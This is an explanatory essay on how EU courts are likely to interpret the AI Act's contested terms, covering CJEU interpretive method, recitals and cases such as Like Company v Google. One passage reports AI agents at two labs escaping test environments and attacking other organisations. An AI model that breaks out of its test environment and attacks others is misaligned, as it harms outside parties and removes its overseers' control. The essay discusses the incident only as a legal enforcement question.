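# How EU courts will interpret the contested terms of the AI Act, and what that means for oversight

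## The AI Act, and who decides what its words mean

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states without national laws to put it into effect. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties start to apply in stages that run to 2028, and the EU amended it in July 2026. A developer in California or Hangzhou also has to comply if it puts its AI on the European market.

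A company's duties under the AI Act depend on whether its product is an "AI system", whether that system is "high-risk", whether the company is a "provider", and whether a model is "general-purpose" or carries "systemic risk". For several of these terms, it is not always clear what they cover, and a company that misjudges whether one applies can face a large fine. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has published its interpretation of many of them, but only the EU's courts in Luxembourg can give an interpretation that binds everyone.

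### What the Act requires

The Act covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A general-purpose AI model is a trained component that can be used in many such products. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as an interface. On this account, ChatGPT is a system and the GPT model underneath it is a general-purpose AI model.

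The Act's rules for AI systems get stricter as the use gets more dangerous. Some practices are banned. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, scraping the internet for facial images to build recognition databases, and "nudification" apps. High-risk systems are legal but regulated, and they fall into two groups. Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses, including exam scoring, hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, and AI can be high-risk when it is a product covered by one of those laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Providers in both groups must run a risk management system, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Below that level, Article 50 requires only that people know when they are talking to a machine and that generators of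 synthetic images or text mark their output. Most AI systems are subject to none of these rules.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The provider of such a model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name, must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the large-scale risks they pose, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples of these risks, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control.

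### Which duties apply now

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The lawmakers explained in recital 40 (recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and explain it) that the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that should have supervised the rules. The table lists the revised dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, along with the deadline for older models.

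| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy, the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to enforce the model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generators already on the market before August 2026 |
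| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

In December 2026 the bans, transparency duties and model rules all apply, but most of the high-risk regime is at least a year away. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes August 2027 as the general deadline for older models, which gives their providers two extra years.

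### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission acts through the AI Office, its department for supervising these models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could previously only engage informally with providers. It can now compel them, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

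No enforcement decision under the model rules, such as a finding of a breach, a fine or an order to withdraw a model, had come to light by 6 December 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Providers whose models have systemic risk got extra questions. In September a Commission spokesperson told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, called this remark new in connection with actual incidents.

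Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

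This dispute is already about the Act's wording. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development until the system or model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contest its reach. Bloomberg's sources took the opposite view, that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The answer may depend largely on whether the models involved were already on the market in some form. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs. It is far from obvious that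 an unplanned escape fits that definition.

### Who reads the Act first

Companies have to apply the Act's terms long before a judge interprets them. In most cases no EU authority certifies in advance that a model is general-purpose or that a system is not high-risk, so the provider decides, usually with lawyers. For example, the maker of a hiring tool may conclude that its product falls within Annex III but poses no significant risk. Article 6(3) then exempts it from most of the high-risk duties, provided that it documents the assessment and registers the system in an EU database. Developers of the most capable models must notify the Commission themselves. Companies have an interest in reading the terms narrowly, and a narrow reading can stand for years if nobody objects.

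Regulators interpret the Act next, and which regulator does so depends on the product. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment also makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group, and of systems within the very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, and DLA Piper notes that member states have been slow to do so. Twenty-seven sets of authorities can easily interpret "high-risk" in different ways, and recital 40 of the amendment mentions "the risk of divergent interpretation".

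The Commission tries to reduce that risk with guidelines that explain how it reads the Act but do not bind the courts. It published guidelines on the banned practices and on the definition of "AI system" in February 2025, on providers of general-purpose models in July 2025 and on transparency in July 2026, with a draft on high-risk classification in between.

### Who reads it last

The EU treaties give the final say on the Act's meaning to the Court of Justice of the European Union, an institution made up of two courts. The higher is the Court of Justice, and the lower is the General Court, which is the first to hear companies' challenges to Commission decisions. National courts apply the Act in ordinary disputes, but they cannot settle its meaning for the whole Union or annul the AI Office's decisions. For instance, when the office needs a national judge's permission to inspect a company's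 premises, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but under the amendment only the EU courts in Luxembourg can review the legality of the office's decision.

A question about the Act can reach the EU courts in Luxembourg by two routes. The first is the preliminary ruling, in which a national judge who needs to know what an EU provision means pauses the case and asks the Court of Justice, under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A court whose judgment nobody can appeal must ask, unless the answer is already clear. The Court of Justice interprets the provision, the national judge decides the case, and courts elsewhere in the EU follow the interpretation. In the SCHUFA case, for example, a lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the applicant wanted to see the data behind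 the score. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked whether producing such a score is in itself an automated decision under the EU's data protection law. In December 2023 the Court of Justice answered that it is, if the lender draws strongly on the score.

In an annulment action, under Article 263 of the same treaty, a company that receives a decision from an EU institution has two months to ask the General Court to strike it down. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, brought such an action after the Commission designated it a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act, a status with extra duties for services that have at least 45 million monthly users. Zalando argued that only customers who had seen goods from outside sellers should count. The General Court ruled against it in September 2025 because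 Zalando could not tell those customers from the others, so the Commission could count all 83 million. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk, and a developer could challenge that designation in the same way.

How a term reaches the EU courts will depend mostly on who supervises the systems or models it covers. The Commission alone supervises models, so disputes over "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk" should reach Luxembourg mainly as annulment actions. National authorities largely supervise high-risk systems, so disputes over "high-risk" should arrive as questions from national judges. The first questions about the Act, from Bulgarian courts, are already pending. National courts might also have to interpret the terms for models. For example, a company that builds on someone else's model might sue for technical information it believes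 the developer owes it, and the judge might then need to know whether the model is general-purpose.

An annulment action can also only challenge acts with binding legal effects. Under the amendment's rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple request" for information, although any answer it gives must be correct. A request by formal decision exposes the company to fines, and the AI Office must tell the company that it has the right to have the Court review the decision. The requests sent to model providers in August were titled "Simple request for information", which may partly explain why there appears to be no judgment yet on any of the model terms. Opening formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably not lead to a case by itself either, since the EU courts generally treat that step as preparation for a later decision. Cases also take time. Zalando waited a little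 over two years for its judgment, though ByteDance, TikTok's owner, used a fast-track procedure to get one in eight months on its designation under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act.

### Four ways for a term to be unclear

The most important term the Act leaves undefined is "AI model". Article 3 contains more than sixty definitions, including one that describes a "general-purpose AI model" as a type of AI model, but none for "AI model" itself. It is therefore uncertain whether a retrained copy is a new model, or whether several networks that produce answers together are one model or many.

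Other terms are ambiguous, meaning the text supports two distinct readings and a court has to choose between them. The definition of "provider" in Article 3(3) covers a body that develops a model, or that has one developed and places it on the market under its own name. Grammatically, the condition about placing the model on the market could apply to both cases or only to the second. A laboratory that builds a model and keeps it to itself is a provider only if the condition applies to the second case alone. The usual reading is that it applies to both, and Article 2 supports this, since it applies the model rules to providers who place models on the EU market.

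Vagueness is a different problem, in which readers know roughly what a term means but not exactly where it stops applying. A general-purpose model, for example, must be capable of competently performing "a wide range of distinct tasks". A model that writes essays, computer code and legal summaries clearly qualifies, and a chess engine clearly does not. A model that only transcribes speech, but does so in ninety languages, is harder to place. Reading "wide range" more closely will not settle how many tasks are enough.

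Finally, a definition can rest on other unclear words. Article 3(65) ties "systemic risk" to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to work out which models are the most advanced, and in what respect, and the answer changes every few months.

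Lawmakers can sometimes fix a definition that relies on an unexplained term before a court has to interpret it. The definition of "safety component", which decides whether much product software is high-risk, originally depended in part on the phrase "safety function", which the Act did not explain. In recital 7 of the 2026 amendment, Parliament and the Council acknowledged that the definition was not clear enough for providers to apply and risked covering too many systems. A system now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Because the provider determines the intended purpose, the amendment also leaves more of the initial interpretation to the provider.

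## The wording, context and purpose test

When the meaning of a term is in dispute, the Court of Justice looks at its wording, its context and the purpose of the rules it belongs to. The Court stated this method in *Merck* (292/82) in 1983, and EU judges have repeated it many times since. No treaty or regulation prescribes the method, which the Court developed case by case. Nothing suggests that the Court would treat the AI Act differently.

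### Why an obvious reading may be wrong

A year before *Merck*, the Court explained in *CILFIT* (283/81) why plain wording is often a poor guide in EU law. Italian wool importers had challenged a levy for health inspections, and the case reached Italy's highest civil court. The health ministry argued that EU law was too clear to justify referring a question to the Court of Justice. The Court replied that a court of last resort may treat a point as clear only if the correct reading leaves no room for reasonable doubt. The judge must also be convinced that judges in other member states and at the Court of Justice would find it equally obvious.

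The Court gave national judges several reasons to hesitate. EU laws exist in many languages, all equally authentic, so interpreting a provision means comparing the versions. EU law also has its own vocabulary, and a legal concept can have a different meaning there than in national law. Finally, a judge has to read each provision in the light of EU law as a whole, its objectives and its state of development when the judge applies the provision. Because that state of development counts, the Court need not tie a term in the AI Act to the technology that existed when lawmakers adopted the Act.

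The EU had seven official languages in 1982 and has 24 now, and hardly any judge can read them all. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (C-561/19), in 2021, the Court of Justice accepted that a national judge need not examine every language version. The judge must still consider any differences he or she knows about, especially when a party has pointed them out and verified them. If a national supreme court wrongly concludes that "safety component" has an obvious meaning, it can decide a case without referring the question to the Court of Justice.

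### Everyday meaning and EU-wide meaning

If a provision does not refer to national law, the Court normally gives its terms an autonomous meaning, which is the same throughout the EU. A national court therefore cannot use national product liability law to decide who counts as a "provider" under the AI Act. If the law does not define a term, the Court starts from its usual meaning in everyday language.

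*Deckmyn* (C-201/13) illustrates both rules. A Flemish nationalist politician had handed out calendars whose cover imitated a well-known comic book, and the rights holders sued. He called the drawing a parody, a term that EU copyright law does not define. In 2014 the Court held that "parody" has an autonomous meaning, even though each member state may choose whether to have a parody exception to copyright. The Court said that in everyday language a parody evokes an existing work while noticeably differing from it, and expresses humour or mockery. It refused to add conditions that the text did not contain, such as that the parody be original in its own right.

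Everyday language is less useful for interpreting the AI Act. Most people have no settled idea of where one "AI model" ends and another begins, and engineers use the word loosely. For such terms, the Court would have to rely more on context, purpose and the recitals.

### Comparing the languages

No language version of an EU law has priority over the others. In *Stauder* (29/69), an EU scheme let people on welfare buy surplus butter cheaply. The German version required them to hand over a coupon bearing their name, while other versions required only a coupon that could be matched to a person. A man in Ulm objected that giving his name to the shopkeeper was humiliating. The Court refused to read the German version in isolation and chose the less intrusive requirement, which was enough to achieve the scheme's aim.

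The number of people who speak a language makes no difference either. In *EMU Tabac* (C-296/95), British smokers used an agent to order cigarettes from Luxembourg, where duty was lower. The lower duty applied only to goods that buyers transported themselves, and the Danish and Greek versions of the directive made it particularly clear that goods transported by an agent did not qualify. The Court held that the small number of Danish and Greek speakers in the EU was no reason to disregard those versions.

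The AI Act's English definition of "provider" leaves room to argue that a laboratory is covered even if it keeps its own model to itself. Comparing the Act's language versions helps with this ambiguity. The German and French versions join "develops or has developed" into one phrase with one object, and then add "and places it on the market". The market condition therefore naturally applies to a laboratory that develops its own model too, and the ambiguity barely exists in German.

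### Context and purpose

Context includes the rest of the article, the structure of the law and related EU legislation. The legal scholar Petric considers context the most characteristic part of the Court's reasoning, and proposes calling the Court "a contextualist court" instead of the more familiar "teleological" (reasoning from purpose). On this view, the Court relies on context even when interpreting the wording or identifying the purpose.

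A recent opinion by Advocate General Laila Medina is an example of this test. Advocates General are members of the Court of Justice of the European Union who propose solutions in some cases before the judges decide, but their opinions do not bind the judges. Until at least 2015, Facebook's registration page described the service as free, and a German consumer association argued that users in fact pay with their data. German courts disagreed because users pay no money. According to the Court's press release, *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), Medina starts with the wording of the consumer directive, which bans describing a product as free when the consumer must pay but does not limit payment to money. She then turns to other EU laws that recognise contracts in which people exchange data for a digital service. Some of these laws are more recent than the Facebook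 page, so they cannot change what the older rule means, but she uses them to show how EU lawmakers regard such exchanges. Finally, she considers the directive's purpose, reasoning that if only money counted, consumers would lose protection in the markets where they find it hardest to see what they are giving up.

Medina also rejected an argument that companies are likely to make about the AI Act. Meta argued that the terms in the consumer directive's list of banned practices must be read narrowly because the list is closed. Medina answered that only the legislature can add practices to a closed list, but that the practices already on it need not be read narrowly. The AI Act's bans also form a closed list, so if the Court agrees with her, the same argument would do little to help a company accused of social scoring, for example.

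The purpose step includes a rule about practical effect, often called *effet utile*. If a provision has several possible readings and only one keeps it effective, the Court chooses that one. *Saarland* (187/87), decided in 1988, concerned the French nuclear power station at Cattenom, near the German border. The Euratom Treaty required France to give the Commission data on its plans for disposing of radioactive waste. France authorised the discharges and argued that it could inform the Commission at any time before they began. The Court disagreed, because the Commission's opinion could hardly influence a decision the French authorities had already taken. Similar disputes could arise wherever the AI Act requires a developer to inform the AI Office, and a reading that let the information arrive too late to be useful would be difficult to defend.

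The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies the same tools to a text that is not law, the voluntary code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The report examines literal meaning, surrounding text and related law, and purpose to establish who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. It also considers practical effect and proportionality.

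### When the steps conflict

The Court does not rank wording, context and purpose in a fixed order, but purpose cannot override wording that is clear and precise. The Court applied this rule in *Mensing II* (C-180/22) in 2023. A German art dealer bought works from artists in other EU countries and paid value added tax (VAT) on the purchases. He then resold them under a scheme that taxes only the dealer's margin, which is the selling price minus the purchase price. He wanted to count the VAT as part of the purchase price, because otherwise he would pay tax on a tax. The Court ruled against him because the directive defines the purchase price as what the supplier receives, and the VAT had gone to the tax office.

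Three months later the Court was much freer with the wording in *LATAM* (C-238/22). An airline had told a passenger more than two weeks in advance that it would not carry her on her return flight. EU law defines denied boarding as a refusal to carry passengers who have presented themselves for boarding, which she had not done because there was no point in going to the airport. The Court still held that she was entitled to compensation, because the regulation aims for a high level of passenger protection and airlines could otherwise avoid paying by refusing people early.

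VATupdate's *C-238/22 LATAM vs C-180/22 Mensing II* (2023) presents the pair as evidence that conflicts between the steps can produce unforeseeable results and irrational distinctions. One possible explanation is that the VAT definition directly addressed what counts as the price, whereas lawmakers defining denied boarding seem to have assumed an ordinary refusal at the airport and overlooked a refusal by telephone. On that account, the Court fills gaps that lawmakers did not notice but does not rewrite their choices. But it is often hard to tell a gap from a choice. The air passenger regulation gave compensation for cancelled flights and did not mention it for delayed ones, which looks like a choice. In *Sturgeon* (C-402/07), in 2009, the Court still extended compensation to delays of three hours or more.

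Legal scholars have complained about this for some time. *Extensive interpretation of the law in CJEU case law in VAT*, a chapter in a book on recent tax judgments, criticises the Court for reflecting too little on method when it goes beyond the wording, and for correcting lawmakers too often. Doroga and Mercescu (2021) warn against expecting too much from methods of interpretation. They discuss how Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused in 2020 to follow a CJEU judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases because it found the reasoning incomprehensible. Such refusals are rare, but they show that the CJEU's authority depends partly on whether national judges find its reasoning convincing.

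In the AI Act, the limit should be firmest where the text contains a number or an express condition. A court could not cite public safety to raise the maximum fine for model providers above the figures in the Act, but a phrase such as "wide range of distinct tasks" sets no comparable limit.

### "Pastiche": the method applied to an undefined word

*Pelham II* (C-590/23) is a good guide to how the Court might treat an undefined term in the AI Act. In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham took about two seconds of rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk, and looped it under a rap song. Members of the band sued, and the litigation has lasted more than 25 years. In 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court whether the sample could be a "pastiche". EU copyright law allows an exception for "caricature, parody or pastiche" but does not define any of these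 terms.

Everyday usage left the meaning of "pastiche" open. The word usually means an imitation of someone's style, but it can also mean a medley of borrowed pieces, which fits a sample much better. Context narrows the meaning. Because the word appears next to "caricature" and "parody", it should cover something that they do not, and humour cannot be essential to it. The list of exceptions is also closed, and it would lose its point if "pastiche" covered every creative reuse of someone else's work. The exception's purpose supports both broad and narrow readings, because it exists to balance the interests of rights holders against artistic freedom.

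In June 2025, Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou proposed a fairly narrow definition of pastiche as a work that openly imitates the style of an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and is meant to be recognised as an imitation. The Court adopted a somewhat broader definition in its 2026 judgment. It held that a pastiche evokes existing works while differing noticeably from them, and uses some of their protected elements to enter into a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with them. That dialogue can take the form of imitating a style or paying homage. The Court also held that nobody has to prove what the artist intended, because it is enough that someone who knows the original would recognise the pastiche.

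Emiliou and the judges applied the same test to the same word and still reached different boundaries. The test ruled out both a complete ban on sampling and unrestricted sampling, but left a choice in between. The Court answered with criteria, which the German judges must then apply to two seconds of drumming. A judgment on "general-purpose AI model" would probably also set a few criteria for what makes tasks distinct and their range wide, without a minimum number of tasks. The journal *SCRIPTed* has already published a comment by Élodie Migliore on the sampling judgment's effect on AI-generated works, which Djojosugito and Wasden (2026) present in *Editorial Introduction*.

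### *Like Company* and an exception older than chatbots

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), shows how the Court's method applies to technology that lawmakers did not foresee, although the case does not concern the AI Act. In July 2023, one of Like Company's Hungarian news websites reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary of the article, and the answer described a special pool, with measurements, and public criticism of the plan, none of which was in the article.

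Like Company sued Google under Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive, which gives press publishers rights over the online use of their publications. It alleged that Google had used its articles both to train the models behind Gemini and to produce answers. The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions. Two were whether training involves copying and, if so, whether an exception for "text and data mining" permits it. The other two concerned the chatbot's answers.

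#### Why the training questions may go unanswered

The Court normally presumes that a national judge's questions are relevant, but it refuses to answer a hypothetical question, meaning one whose answer could not affect the outcome of the dispute. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, recommends refusing both training questions for that reason. The press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), gives two grounds. First, there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. Second, Article 15 covers only "online use" of press publications, and training is not an online use, so the publisher's right would not have applied even with proof of training.

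The rule against hypothetical questions will also limit what the Court can say about the AI Act. A developer cannot ask the Court for advice on whether its model is general-purpose. If a national judge added a broad question about models to a dispute over a hiring tool, the Court would probably not answer it.

#### Reading the mining exception

Szpunar discussed training anyway, to help the judges in case they disagreed with him, but warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. He interpreted the mining exception by its text, context and purpose, and concluded that it generally permits training.

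The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", and names patterns, trends and correlations as examples. Training fits this definition comfortably, because a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model predicts text well, and those numbers come to record statistical regularities in the material. The definition covers "any" technique and its list of results is expressly open, which weighs against the objection that lawmakers in 2019 were thinking of analysts who search a collection for trends, and that a chatbot generates new text instead of reporting on old text.

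The surrounding provisions support the wide reading. The directive has a separate mining exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, so the general one in Article 4 must have been meant to reach further, including to companies. In return, rights holders can opt out of it. The AI Act, adopted five years later, requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs, which would make little sense if training fell outside the exception. As in Medina's opinion, the later law cannot change the meaning of the earlier one, but it is strong evidence of how lawmakers understood it. The directive's purpose was to give companies that mine data legal certainty and to encourage innovation, while the opt-out let rights holders keep control of their works.

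An EU copyright exception must also pass the "three-step test": it may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder's interests. Szpunar found that this test did not call for a different result. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a paper on the same case, disagrees and argues that the test makes the mining exception incompatible with generative uses. The disagreement is mainly over how much AI harms the market for the original works, a factual question that dictionaries and directives do little to answer.

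Szpunar's reading also limits the permission. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers must have lawful access to the material, which rules out using pirate sites or getting around technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, and a website's robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors what they may collect, is sufficient. Szpunar suggested that rights holders could use the training summaries required by the AI Act to check whether developers respect their wishes. The AI Act's terms therefore affect copyright disputes too, because only providers of general-purpose models must publish these summaries.

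#### The chatbot's answers

Szpunar advised the Court to focus on how Gemini answers questions. The chatbot retrieves web pages and bases its reply on them, which he considered an online use of the articles. He relied on the purpose of the right to limit its scope. Article 15 protects a publisher's investment in producing an article but does not give the publisher a monopoly on the news, so a chatbot may repeat the facts. It may infringe the right if it gets around a barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer reproduces the article's way of expressing the facts so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo notes that the dolphin summary probably did not infringe the right under that test.

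The European Copyright Society, a group of independent scholars, had urged more restraint. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) objected that the Hungarian court had confused chatbots, language models and search engines, and also training and answering. It suggested that if the Court took the case at all, it should deal with the two questions about answers together. Szpunar did so, but he also proposed a test for when an answer replaces an article. The society had proposed no comparable test, as a member of its drafting committee notes in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026). The society wanted the Court to stay within the limits of the publishers' right and avoid broad conclusions from uncertain facts. It also worried that a hasty judgment on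 a fast-moving technology could push Europe towards AI that a few foreign multinationals offer under licence. The Commission wanted the Court to reject the whole request. Szpunar disagreed, although he called the Hungarian court "evidently lost in the AI landscape".

The case for restraint is stronger because the purpose step depends on factual assumptions. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counted 34 points in Szpunar's opinion that contain claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. One claim is that Szpunar's reading leaves publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need their articles. Yet Szpunar acknowledged that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. If so, publishers have much less leverage than his conclusion assumes.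 Schrepel does not say the unsourced claims are false, and calls several of them standard. He objects that Szpunar decided what the right covers before asking how the market works.

The judges had not ruled by early December 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. The Court often follows its Advocates General but does not have to, as *Pelham II* showed. If it leaves the training questions open, they may come before it again soon, because Hungarian courts have referred two more cases on generative AI and copyright, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* (C-806/26) and *Mobilguru* (C-829/26).

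### The AI Act has several purposes

In *Like Company* the purpose of the publishers' right was fairly easy to identify. The AI Act's purpose is harder to identify because Article 1 lists several aims: improving the single market, promoting human-centred and trustworthy AI, ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. Each aim is a legitimate basis for a purposive argument, and different aims can favour opposite readings of the same term.

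If the model that only transcribes speech, but in ninety languages, counts as general-purpose, a company that builds a medical dictation tool on it is entitled to technical information from the developer, which helps to protect patients. If it does not, a small developer avoids the cost of complying with the model rules. The single market aim does not support either reading, but it requires the same answer in every member state, and so perhaps gives some weight to criteria that different authorities would apply in the same way.

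The exclusion for research and testing in Article 2(8) creates a sharper conflict. The Court interprets derogations from a general scheme strictly, and the aim of protecting safety also favours a narrow exclusion. A narrow reading would help the Commission if it took action over the AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. But the Court must not read an exclusion so strictly that it loses its practical effect, a principle that *Deckmyn* applied to the parody exception. If any accident during a test could bring the test within the Act, laboratories would never know in advance whether the exclusion covered them, and it would do little to support research.

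Other EU laws with more than one aim give some indication of how the Court might choose. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, protects personal data but is also meant to let data move freely between member states. The Court has often put protection first, as when it read "automated decision" widely in *SCHUFA*. But it does not always take the widest reading. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), it held that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them.

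The AI Act gives companies better arguments for a narrow reading than the privacy regulation does. Its aims include innovation, and it puts its heaviest duties on a minority of systems, so a reading that made most AI "high-risk" would conflict with its structure. The 2026 amendment strengthens those arguments because it postponed the high-risk rules and narrowed the definition of "safety component". *CILFIT* requires judges to consider the law as it stands when they apply it, so a company could cite the amendment as evidence of the Act's current purpose. The Commission could answer that lawmakers changed the dates and some definitions but kept the promise of a high level of protection.

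## What recitals can and cannot do

Lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024 with 113 articles and 180 recitals. The recitals state the reasons for the law, as the EU treaties require for every EU law. Many of them are more concrete than the articles they explain. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its "significant generality" and gives no figure. Recital 98 gives a figure of a billion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Regulators and companies would both find this figure easier to apply than the phrase "significant generality", but whether they can rely on it depends on the legal force of a recital.

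### No binding force

The Court of Justice stated the basic rule in *Nilsson* (C-162/97), a 1998 case about cattle breeding. Gunnar Nilsson had four cows inseminated with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed whose heavy muscles make Caesarean births more common. Swedish prosecutors charged him, the seller and the inseminator, partly under rules against breeding that causes animals to suffer. But an EU directive barred member states from obstructing the use of semen from bulls that another member state had tested and accepted, and Belgium had accepted these bulls. The Swedish court asked whether Sweden could make an exception because a recital said that breeding must avoid "any impairment of the pedigree" and that bulls must be free of hereditary defects.

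The Court said no, because a recital has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. It also saw no contradiction between the recital and the directive. The lawmakers relied on tests in the bull's home country to keep out hereditary defects, so the recital explained the directive's system and gave Sweden no right to question the results.

Later judgments, including *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (C-136/04), a 2005 case about export refunds for cheese, added that a recital cannot support a reading "clearly contrary" to an article's wording. Otherwise, the Court treats recitals as part of the context when it interprets a provision. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (215/88, 1989), the Court had already said that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one.

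These limits depend on how clear the article is. Sweden lost because the directive's ban on national obstacles allowed no exception. If an article uses a broad or undefined term, almost no reading is "clearly contrary" to it, so a recital can decide the case.

### "Mutagenesis" and the arrival of gene editing

The closest precedent for the AI Act is *Confédération paysanne* (C-528/16), in which the Court had to apply an exemption to technology that developed after the exemption was written. Directive 2001/18, the EU's main law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), requires a risk assessment and authorisation before anyone releases a GMO into the environment or sells it. The directive exempts organisms produced by techniques listed in an annex. One entry is just the word "mutagenesis", which the directive does not define.

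Mutagenesis means altering an organism's own genes, in principle without inserting foreign DNA. When lawmakers adopted the directive in 2001, breeders did this at random by exposing plants to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. Gene editing, which came into use later, changes the genome at a chosen point. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight associations objected that new techniques could produce herbicide-resistant crops that carried risks similar to those of other GMOs but escaped all the checks. They asked the French prime minister to repeal the national version of the exemption, and went to court when he did not. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, asked the Court of Justice whether the exemption covered all mutagenesis or only the older methods.

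Advocate General Michal Bobek favoured the wide reading. According to the Court's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-528/16* (2018), he thought a general category such as "mutagenesis" should include every technique understood to belong to it at the time of the case, including new ones. The only limit he considered relevant was the annex's express condition, which excludes techniques that use recombinant nucleic acid molecules (roughly, genetic material joined together in a laboratory) or most other GMOs.

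Recital 17 was a difficulty for Bobek. It stated that the directive was not meant for organisms from techniques with an established history of conventional use and "a long safety record", and gene editing had neither. But the Commission had put the same sentence into its proposal for an earlier directive, adopted in 1990, when the text did not yet contain any exemption for mutagenesis. Bobek concluded that the recital and the exemption were unrelated, and set the recital aside. The Commission and the Council also told the Court that the recital was a mere statement and did not distinguish between kinds of mutagenesis.

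Krämer disputed this in *The genome editing technique is covered by Directive 2001/18* (2018), an analysis commissioned by Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering. He asked which techniques the recital was about, if not mutagenesis. He argued that in both 1990 and 2001, only mutation by radiation or chemicals and some forms of cell fusion had a long safety record. He gave little weight to what the institutions said at a hearing at least 17 years after adopting the text.

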